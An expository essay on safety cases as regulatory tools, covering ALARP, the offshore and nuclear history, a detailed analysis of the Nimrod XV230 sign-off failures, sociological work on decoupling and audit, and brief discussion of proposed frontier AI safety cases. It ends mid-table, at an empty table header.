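# Safety cases as instruments of legitimation and licenses to deploy

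## What a safety case is and what it means to accept one

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The organization that runs the hazardous activity, which British law calls the duty holder, writes the case, and someone else usually has to accept it before the activity can begin. Companies that run nuclear power stations, offshore oil platforms and railways have worked this way for decades, especially in Britain. Since 2024, researchers and developers have proposed the same approach for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

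Supporters like safety cases because writing one makes an organization examine its own hazards closely. Critics reply that an accepted safety case also has social and legal effects, and that it can make the safety of a dangerous activity seem settled even when the evidence is thin.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company wants to store propane in a pressurized steel tank. Overfilling can burst the tank, because liquid propane needs room to expand as it warms. The company's safety case might include the *claim* that overfilling will not burst the tank. The *argument* is that the tank has two level sensors, each of which can close the inlet valve on its own, so overfilling could burst the tank only if a worker missed the rising level and both sensors failed during the same delivery. The *evidence* is test records in which each sensor failed about one test in a hundred.

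If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail when needed is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. If a worker makes that slip about once a year, the company can then expect one overfilled tank in 10,000 years.

Suppose that both sensors draw power from the same supply, and that a tenth of all sensor failures come from that supply. Both sensors then fail together about 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 of the time, ten times as often as if their failures were independent. The test records are still accurate, but the argument fails because it uses records about single sensors as proof about the pair. A reviewer who checks only the records will miss this.

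Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list two components besides argument and evidence. The objectives define how safe the system must be, which for the tank means how rare a burst must be. The scope defines the conditions under which the argument holds, here the particular tank, gas and delivery method. They add that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them, and that the top claim must concern an outcome. A claim that the sensors meet the industry standard may be true and useful, but it doesn't establish whether the tank will burst.

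### From first draft to revision

Under Britain's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the duty holder is the operator of a production platform or the owner of another installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. The duty holder must demonstrate in its safety case that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and assessed how likely and how serious each accident would be, and that its management system is adequate to ensure compliance with the law. It must also have an independent verifier examine the safety-critical equipment. A platform operator must send the case to the regulator at least six months before starting up, and may not operate until the regulator has accepted it.

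What reviewers do in those months varies. Wilkinson, an official in the Australian government's offshore safety section who drew mainly on British experience, describes in *Safety Cases* (2002) teams of specialists who study the documents and challenge the operator over them, sometimes for a long time. They check a good deal on site before accepting the case for a new installation, but for other installations much of the checking comes afterwards, through inspections. Those inspections quite often find well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases make conditions look better than they are.

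So acceptance is a narrower act than the word suggests. The reviewer decides that the analysis of hazards is reasonable and that the proposed controls are capable of working. Whether workers apply those controls on a wet night in February is something the inspectors have to find out later. Acceptance does bind the duty holder, though. Wilkinson explains that the accepted description of how the company will run the installation becomes law for that installation, so that running it any other way is an offence. (What acceptance does to the legal position of the reviewer is a separate question.)

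After acceptance, a safety case is supposed to change with the installation. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the British offshore industry's trade body OEUK, quotes official guidance that safety cases should be "living" documents. Under the 2015 regulations, the duty holder must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results. A revision that materially changes the case has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also order revisions, giving its reasons, and can suspend the case if the duty holder's response is unsatisfactory. The installation must stay shut during a suspension.

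### How safe is safe enough

No tank or platform is perfectly safe, so reviewers need a standard for what counts as acceptably safe. In Britain, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The duty holder must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would reduce. In the guide's examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly isn't.

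This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a precaution has to be worth at least what it costs. Suppose a third sensor on the propane tank would cost £20,000 and prevent harm that analysts value at £10,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify fitting it. Under ALARP the company may still have to, because a cost of twice the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate. HSE offers no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate, except that a larger risk justifies a larger disproportion. In most cases its inspectors skip the calculation and compare the company's precautions with recognized good practice. They also accept that some harm will happen even where a company has fully met the standard.

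All this leaves a lot to judgment, and calculation can mislead that judgment. Wilkinson describes an offshore gas platform whose main export pipeline ran along a corridor next to the sleeping quarters. According to the numerical risk assessment, no changes were necessary. Engineers who relied on good practice disagreed. They thought it would be unreasonable to require moving the pipeline, but reasonable to require stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and a system to release the gas automatically. The platform got all three.

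ALARP goes together with goal-setting regulation, which specifies the result and leaves the means to the duty holder, as in the Factories Act 1961: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". Prescriptive rules specify the precaution. Wilkinson's example is a British rule of 1965 that barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. For the propane tank, a prescriptive rule would name the type of sensor, and a goal-setting rule would tell the company to prevent overfilling so far as is reasonably practicable.

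Prescriptive regulation has a respectable record. Wilkinson notes that many people credited the power press rules, and the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents. But nobody can write detailed rules for a plant that regulators have never seen. A regulator that sets goals instead needs the company to explain how it will meet them and why its approach will work. The company does this in a safety case. Once the regulator accepts the safety case, the company has in effect written prescriptive rules for itself.

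### Windscale, Piper Alpha and after

The method began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts that the fire led to the first Nuclear Installations Act and a dedicated inspectorate. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation. According to Wilkinson, every nuclear plant must have a license under the Act before it operates, and one of the standard license conditions requires an adequate safety case. Chemical plants came next, after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974 and an accident at Seveso in Italy two years later prompted a European directive. From 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write a "safety report" much like a safety case.

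The offshore oil industry stayed outside all this until 6 July 1988, when gas equipment exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental. The fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British parliament, includes energy secretary John Wakeham's summary of the findings. Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control, and found that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that safety was in hand.

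Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly, and had found faults. A breakdown in the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that controls who may work on what equipment, had figured in an earlier accident for which Occidental was fined, and the same system failed again in 1988. Cullen concluded that the authorities had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety as a whole. (They were also stretched. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, put it to Wakeham that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations.)

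Cullen made 106 recommendations. His central one was that every operator should assess its whole installation and present the results to a single regulator as a safety case, and that no new installation should start up until its case was accepted. He also recommended that new regulations mostly set goals. The government accepted all 106. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the change as a move from enforcing one set of rigid rules on every installation through inspection to requiring operators to show that they could work safely. Regulations followed in 1992. After 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to run an installation in British waters without an accepted case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

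Railways adopted safety cases too, and Cullen encountered them again when he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Witnesses told him that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. The armed forces used safety cases for aircraft, including the Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. More recently, safety cases have come into use for high-rise buildings.

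In 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI developers write a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model, and that an independent party review it. They sketched one based on inability, which would argue that a model is safe to release because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The sample objective was a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and the evidence included capability tests and reports from outside experts who had tried to draw out dangerous behavior. They presented the sketch as an illustration and did not vouch for its soundness. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute began a research program on safety cases in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety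 policies.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, think the AI proposals have dropped part of that tradition's practice. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is scrapped, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that the fact that it didn't crash in tests is only a small part of the case for its safety.

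### Finding hazards and justifying decisions

That disagreement stems from the two jobs a safety case can do. It can help an organization find hazards, and it can justify a decision to go ahead.

Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, which is sometimes the first time an operator has gone through its installation systematically. Before the regulator had ruled on anything, one company preparing its case found long stretches of pressure relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem, and another decided to move its sleeping quarters onto a separate structure 70 meters from the rest of the complex.

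Buhl and colleagues also expect developers to discover weaknesses by writing their reasoning down, but they define the safety case largely by its second purpose, informing a "go/no go" decision. Somebody has to be able to read it and decide.

One document can serve both purposes, and the law requires it to, but the two purposes encourage different behavior. An engineer looking for hazards on the propane tank follows the wiring back and finds the shared power supply, ideally while moving a cable is still cheap. An engineer asked to justify a tank already full of gas has good reason to stop at the test records. The intended reader also affects what gets written. Wilkinson recalls that HSE's inspectors at first pressed for great detail so that they could judge a case and later enforce it, which made the documents less useful to the people running the plant. Some older nuclear installations had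 safety cases made up of thousands of separate documents.

Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, found that military safety cases were written to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have been used to look for what might make it unsafe, and that they tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, suggested to him that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and list the places where they are not controlled well enough.

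### Three charges

Most criticism of safety cases is aimed at the justifying job, and it comes down to three charges.

Wilkinson raises the worry, for regulators, that accepting a safety case shifts responsibility from the duty holder to the reviewer. When an accident follows, the public and press may conclude that whoever accepted the safety case failed too. He thinks that would be fair only if an accepted control plainly could not have worked, and says that accidents usually happen because operators fall short of the standards in their own safety cases. Ministers have insisted that acceptance shifts no responsibility. Wakeham, in Hansard (1991), cites Cullen for the view that nobody can expect a regulator to take on direct responsibility for offshore safety.

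Critics also charge that an accepted safety case protects developers and operators in court and in politics, because they can point to an official's approval when someone sues or asks awkward questions. Lawyers for injured people make the legal complaint, usually about government approvals in general. Some engineers make a version of the political complaint. Haddon-Cave repeats Kelly's warning about the "apologetic safety case", whose writers explain away a known fault because a redesign would be too expensive or embarrassing.

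The last objection is that once a safety case is accepted, people treat the risk as settled and stop looking. Haddon-Cave puts this most strongly, calling the result "paper safety" and the document a "comfort blanket". Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some safety researchers, including Nancy Leveson, think safety cases give a false sense of assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt has raised a similar objection in the AI debate. He argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what people believe about the risk, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable and recommended that the armed forces keep them under the name "risk cases".

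## How the Nimrod safety case was signed off

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, finished refueling in mid-air during a mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Soon afterwards a fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, which listed the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 as H73, with the rating "Tolerable".

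*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, explains how the hazard got that rating. Haddon-Cave blamed the safety case for missing the last good chance to prevent the loss, but he defended safety cases as a method.

### A hot pipe beside the fuel

The Nimrod was a military version of the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to join the RAF, in October 1969. The review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions made about ten years apart. Around 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. It ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. Around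 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that took its hot air from the duct, and around 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refueling in flight.

The duct could reach about 400 degrees. It had previously been needed only occasionally, but the air-conditioning unit kept it hot for the whole flight. The refueling equipment gave fuel a new way to reach the duct. If a crew overfilled the main tank, a blow-off valve just forward of the bay released the excess, which could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints.

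According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, nothing on XV230 had to break for this to happen. The valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the crew and mechanics did their jobs correctly. An analyst who checked how each part might fail could therefore have missed the danger. Finding it meant considering everything in and around that bay together.

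### Four years of work

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, so that operators would find potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun. It ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group in the Ministry of Defence that supported the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped write the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few people there knew it existed.

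The safety case contained errors that a mechanic or pilot could have corrected in minutes. The Military Aviation Authority gives several examples. According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where XV230 later caught fire, but the area had neither. The safety case also wrongly stated that the cross-feed duct was used only while engines were starting, and it relied on pipe insulation that had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some stretches.

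The safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one such leak every fortnight, or 26 a year. At the estimated rate, 26 leaks would take 26 million flying hours, which is roughly 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night for a year. (Even if the authors meant the estimate to apply to each coupling separately, and an aircraft had a hundred of them, it would still take about 30 aircraft flying without a break.)

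### From "Open" to "Tolerable"

When BAE Systems presented its work at handover meetings in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had yet shown them to be under control, and 30% "Unclassified", with no risk rating. The two groups overlap to an unknown extent, and H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had only vaguely recommended further work.

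According to the executive summary, BAE Systems gave the other people at the meetings the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave later told an audience of nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

QinetiQ was supposed to catch such problems. It sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports, which breached the relevant regulations. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that QinetiQ also had a technical assurance manager to stop the company from signing anything it shouldn't. Haddon-Cave found that this check failed too.

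The project team could also have caught the gaps. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task with too little supervision, it did not read the reports carefully, and it never properly appointed the independent safety adviser who should have audited the work. After signing off BAE Systems' two phases, the team had to deal with the hazards BAE Systems had left. It rated H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, the hot-air duct for the air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

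The ministry had therefore formally accepted a hazard that the manufacturer had not assessed, without any change to the duct, the fuel pipes or the bay.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave criticized ten people by name and found incompetence, complacency and cynicism. He also wrote that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Someone who already believes the aircraft is safe will see a safety case as a record of what everyone knows. They will tend to treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and give it the rating they expect for a safe aircraft. A missing test result or an odd claim about a fire extinguisher will seem like a clerical matter. The process can fail this way without anyone being dishonest, because people who are sure of the answer don't check it very hard.

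Thirty years of service was evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft and its use had changed. The configuration that combined the duct, the air-conditioning unit and permanent refueling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began. The RAF had flown the fleet much harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo and then Afghanistan and Iraq, while repeatedly postponing its retirement. The Military Aviation Authority also lists earlier losses, including a Nimrod that its crew ditched after a fire they could not put out.

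The project team also had other demands on its attention. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the review's chapter on the ministry, describes years of reorganization and a target of cutting the logistics organization's costs by 20% in five years. George Baber, the officer leading the project team, told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior oversight above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained, but did not excuse, the failures of Baber and a colleague.

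Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod safety case had problems common to military safety cases. He made a dozen criticisms of them in general, several about who wrote them. Project teams routinely hired outside consultants, some of whom had never examined the aircraft, and left out the crews and mechanics who knew it best. Their cost also bore little relation to the risks.

The safety cases were too long, partly to justify the invoice, and their language was obscure. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, the writers searched design papers from decades earlier and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age. They wrote to comply with a rule, used the same format each time, and set out to argue that the aircraft was safe. Secretaries at consulting firms prepared some of the documents. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure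 and paid little attention to the content. The finished documents then went unused. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from a single computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

This is what Haddon-Cave meant by "paper safety": the organization puts its effort into the document, and then takes comfort from having it.

### What the signatures were worth

A senior officer who looked at the finished safety case in the spring of 2005 could reasonably have concluded that three organizations had examined the Nimrod and agreed about it. The aircraft's manufacturer had analyzed the hazards, an independent adviser had signed off the analysis, and the ministry's own team had accepted it and dealt with the remaining hazards.

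Only BAE Systems had done much analysis, and it had not finished. QinetiQ was supposed to sign as an outside expert that had read the reports and found them sound, but it signed on the basis of a presentation. The project team's signature was supposed to show that the customer was satisfied with what it had bought. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions".

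Suppose, with invented numbers, that BAE Systems' analysts would miss a fatal hazard one time in ten, and that each careful reader of their reports would miss one in ten of the hazards that everyone before them had missed. With two careful readers, the chance that a fatal hazard gets through is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. If neither reader opens the reports, the chance stays at one in ten, but the page of signatures looks the same. Anyone who trusts the signatures as if both readers had done their work is making the same mistake as the company in the propane example, which counted two sensors on one power supply as independent.

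The extra signatures on the Nimrod safety case should therefore hardly have changed anyone's confidence that the aircraft was safe. They may have done some harm, because a person who sees that two others have checked a document has less reason to check it again.

### Would a proper safety case have saved XV230?

Haddon-Cave's central conclusion was that if the safety case had been drawn up with proper skill, care and attention, the fire risks would have been identified and dealt with, and XV230 would not have been lost.

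A competent analysis would very probably have found the hazard, which BAE Systems already had on its list. The errors were easy to check by looking into the bay, asking a crew when the duct was hot or counting the leaks in the maintenance records. Earlier incidents had shown that fuel could escape from the blow-off valve during refueling and get back into the fuselage. According to Army Technology, Baber told the coroner's inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault, and that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

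Dealing with the duct would also probably have prevented this fire, although BAE Systems disputed that anyone could be sure of the cause. The company apologized unreservedly for failings in its work on the safety case, but said the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. It had a point, because the crash site was in hostile territory and most of the wreckage disappeared. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary XV230* reports that investigators worked from photographs, witness interviews, the accident data recorder and a damaged mission tape.

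The main remaining uncertainty is where the fuel came from. The RAF's board of inquiry left open whether it overflowed during refueling or leaked from a coupling. Haddon-Cave, with new evidence, thought an overflow more likely. A third, less likely explanation was that hot air escaping from the duct had damaged the fuel system's seals. The same duct was the heat source in all three explanations, so the RAF would have removed the ignition source if it had stopped using the duct in flight. Air accident investigators in Britain and the US Air Force Safety Center confirmed the board's main conclusions.

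The weakest part of the counterfactual is the assumption that somebody would have acted. In 1998 a team of RAF safety inspectors warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people and too few serviceable aircraft. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* quotes the notes of a meeting that September, in which the warning is dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The same ministry, under heavier financial pressure and with two wars to support, might have found reasons to put off work on the duct as well. But the 1998 warning was about staffing and morale in general, and a catastrophic hazard tied to a specific pipe in a specific bay would have been much harder to dismiss. I think Haddon-Cave's conclusion is probable.

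The claim that a *proper* safety case would have caught the hazard does not show that safety cases work, because "proper" here comes close to meaning "successful". Critics can reasonably ask how often organizations produce proper ones. Haddon-Cave's own evidence strengthens this objection. He found the same defects across military safety cases and pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about the railways. Such widespread misuse may be partly due to the method itself. Haddon-Cave partly conceded this by recommending that the armed forces write their own safety cases and involve the crews and mechanics.

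Haddon-Cave called the military's safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful", but he blamed the loss on the way people had prepared this safety case, on old design flaws and on the ministry's reorganizations. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* overstates his finding when it says the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson complains that Nancy Leveson gave the Nimrod failure too much weight in her criticism of safety cases. He is right that one disaster can't settle whether safety cases work, but neither side has had much other evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) found little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver.

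It is also unclear whether the ministry would have been better off without a safety case, since the hazard had existed for decades before anyone wrote one. Haddon-Cave argued that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. Hardly anyone at Kinloss had heard of the Nimrod safety case, so it can't have reassured the crews much, but it could have reassured the managers who had the authority to do something about the duct.

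### The coroner and the later use of the review

The coroner at the inquest had been harsher, accusing the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommending that it ground the Nimrod fleet until it had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected both the accusation and the recommendation. He thought the coroner had misunderstood the ALARP test. Grounding a fleet in wartime is a very burdensome precaution, so the test does not automatically require it whenever a repair is outstanding. He wrote that the underlying problems were ones of structure, culture and procedure, not indifference.

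The people who signed off the Nimrod safety case presumably cared whether the aircraft caught fire, but their concern had no effect on hazard H73 because none of them thought there was anything to find.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still uses the case to teach its inspectors. Its 2026 guide for them, *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the Nimrod that reproduces Haddon-Cave's dozen complaints, and the Office tells inspectors to read the relevant chapters of the review. The guide lists a "good news culture" and an underlying assumption of safety among the symptoms of a poor safety case. The Office also expects people who write safety cases to disclose where they have used artificial intelligence, such as to draft text or compile arguments, and to make sure that the material is fit for its purpose.

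The Military Aviation Authority's manual devotes a chapter to the Nimrod and the traps that Haddon-Cave described. It also reports that, in the years after his review, military safety cases were still too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim of safety. The authority's auditors found that people in defense aviation poorly understood what a robust safety case was for.

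## Why safety paperwork separates from safety practice

The military safety cases that Haddon-Cave criticized shared defects even though different people wrote them about different aircraft, so part of the explanation probably lies in the organizations that asked for them. Sociologists have studied the general problem since the 1970s under the name decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal procedures and what it does, or between what it does and the result it seeks.

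### Looking proper

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposes that organizations adopt rules, departments and plans partly because other people expect to see them. Meyer and Rowan thought the usual explanation, that these structures help people coordinate complicated work, was incomplete because researchers kept finding organizations that broke their own rules and never carried out their own decisions.

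They call these shared expectations "myths", though a myth in their sense can be true. It is a belief that a certain structure is the proper way to pursue some purpose, and people hold it without checking whether the structure works. Courts, professions and public opinion enforce such beliefs. A company that conforms can borrow money and win contracts more easily, while one that doesn't looks negligent even if its work is just as good.

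Meyer and Rowan's "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) uses safety as an example. Companies need formal safety rules and a safety department to look respectable, and a No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. The paper also discusses the economic forecasts that companies commission to support their plans. Nobody may read or believe a forecast, but it reassures investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Haddon-Cave described safety cases in similar terms 32 years later.

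Meyer and Rowan describe four ways an organization can respond when a general rule doesn't fit a particular workplace, each with a drawback. It can refuse to adopt the expected structure, but then it looks negligent. It can follow the rule rigidly and cut off outside contact, but then the work suffers. It can admit that the structure is for show, which defeats the purpose of having it. Or it can promise reform, which amounts to admitting that the present structure is unsound.

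Most organizations do something easier. They keep the structure and let people get on with the work in whatever way the work requires. Managers avoid looking too closely, inspection becomes a ceremony, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. Meyer and Rowan call this the "logic of confidence". Outsiders join in, since government agencies and accrediting bodies often find it simpler to accept a credential at face value than to look behind it. (QinetiQ's signature on Nimrod reports that it had not read is a fair illustration.)

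Meyer and Rowan expect paperwork to separate from practice mostly where outsiders find it hard to judge results. A buyer can inspect a car, but can't so easily inspect what a school has taught. Protection against major accidents is also hard to judge, because the daily operation of an oil platform reveals very little about its chance of exploding. Even with a very high 1 in 200 chance of explosion each year, a platform has about a 90% chance of getting through 20 years without one. Its managers would probably see the same clean record as those of a platform 50 times safer.

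Meyer and Rowan's 1977 paper is theoretical and reports no new data. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall. They thought people in these organizations often acted in good faith, and that committed staff quietly made things work behind the formal structure.

Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining institutional decoupling* is an early test of the idea in large American corporations. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, these companies were under pressure to show that somebody was controlling their managers, and many announced programs to buy back their own shares. Some bought the shares, while others largely did not carry out the program. Such decoupling was more likely where top executives had power over the board.

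Safety paperwork can separate from practice without anyone intending to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures let practice diverge from policy for different reasons. Some managers faked compliance because outsiders knew too little to catch them. In other companies, the gap was unplanned and grew out of conflicting demands that managers never resolved. The second kind is harder to prevent because there is no dishonest person to identify.

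Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say*, add that the people who demand a procedure may know it is a ritual and silently expect everyone else to know it too. If that is true of a regulator, telling it that the safety cases it holds are hollow won't change much.

### Checking the system in place of the thing

Outside audits often fail to expose such gaps. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained why in *The Audit Society* (1997). Financial auditors cannot check every payment a large company makes, so they look at the company's internal controls, such as who must approve a payment, and test a sample. Power described how this method spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. An auditor who knows nothing about surgery can still check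 whether a hospital has a system for monitoring its surgeons.

If such an auditor visited the company with the propane tank, they would ask whether it has a written procedure for testing the level sensors, whether somebody is in charge of it, and whether the test sheets are signed, but they wouldn't test a sensor. The company could fail this audit because of bad filing even if its sensors were excellent, and it could pass even if its technicians signed the sheets without doing the tests.

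Power subtitled his book *Rituals of Verification*. He meant that an audit can reassure people simply because the auditors carried it out correctly, not that auditors commit fraud. He thought audited organizations tend to respond in one of two ways. Some set up an office to satisfy the auditors so that everyone else can carry on as before, which is decoupling again. In others, producing evidence for the auditor takes over the work itself, and people spend their time on whatever they can document, which he called "colonization".

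Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, examined audits of safety management systems in Australia and listed several ways they fail. Workers have no part in them. Staff produce paperwork just for the audit and pursue a good audit score instead of safety. People are confused about the criteria, and some auditors lack skill or independence. Blewett and O'Keeffe argue that preparing for audits now distracts organizations from making the workplace safe.

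Still, regulators have practical reasons for checking management systems. The few field inspectors who covered Britain's offshore installations before Piper Alpha could not have tested every valve. An auditor can learn from a company's records about places no inspector will visit, but only if those records reliably track its equipment.

### Two gaps

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms of decoupling. When the gap is between policy and practice, an organization doesn't follow its own policies. When the gap is between means and ends, it follows them, but they don't produce the intended result.

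According to *Why safety audits fail*, an article in the safety trade magazine HSM, an audit had raised a problem with the Piper Alpha platform's fire pumps five years before the explosion. On the night, the pumps were set to manual and the staff couldn't reach the controls to start them. HSM also recounts the New Jersey Transit crash of September 2016, which killed one person and injured 114. A federal audit had already told the railroad to provide onboard emergency tools and working fire extinguishers, but it had not done so by the time of the crash. The missing tools didn't cause the crash, but passengers in a wrecked carriage may need them. In both cases the auditors reported the problem, but the organization had no working process for acting on their findings.

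For a gap between means and ends, consider medical devices. In the United States, makers of many devices can get clearance by showing that a new device closely resembles one already on the market. According to Tech Policy Press' *The blind spot in AI safety*, devices met this standard and then failed in use. The makers did what the rule required and the regulator applied it, but resemblance to an approved device was poor evidence about what would happen to patients. (The article is mainly about AI, and it warns that measuring how consistent a model's outputs are could mislead regulators in the same way.)

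The two gaps need different remedies. An inspector can close a gap between policy and practice by comparing the work with the written procedure and requiring people to follow it. If the procedure is ineffective, the same inspector will find nothing wrong, and stricter enforcement can make things worse by taking up time people might have spent on the hazard.

Bromley and Powell think organizations respond with more monitoring and evaluation when it is hard to see whether an activity produces its result. They expect organizations' internal structure to grow more complicated, reform to never end, and money and attention to shift away from the original goal. A safety case that gets longer at every revision while the plant stays the same would fit this pattern.

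They also think the gap between means and ends is now the more common of the two. That is plausible but difficult to confirm, because measuring the gap requires knowing the results, which are hard to observe in such fields.

### How much an acceptance should reassure anyone

The probative value of a safety case review is how much the reviewer's acceptance should change one's confidence that the system is safe.

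In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They see it both in accidents studied with hindsight and in everyday safety work, and they want people to be able to look for it in the activities they rely on now.

The Nimrod sign-off fits the description, as do the paper-trail audits of railway safety cases that Lord Cullen heard about after the Ladbroke Grove crash. Medical device clearance fits too, at least for the devices that failed. In each case somebody examined something other than the hazard itself, such as a presentation, a paper trail or an older device. The result would probably have been favorable even if the system had been dangerous, and most of the people who relied on it didn't know that. The fire pump audit on Piper Alpha did have probative value, because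 it found the fault, but the company made no use of the finding.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe, so before any review a given system has a 90% chance of being safe. Two reviewers each accept 98% of the safe systems, but the lenient reviewer also accepts 90% of the unsafe ones, while the strict reviewer accepts 20%.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
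|---|---|---|
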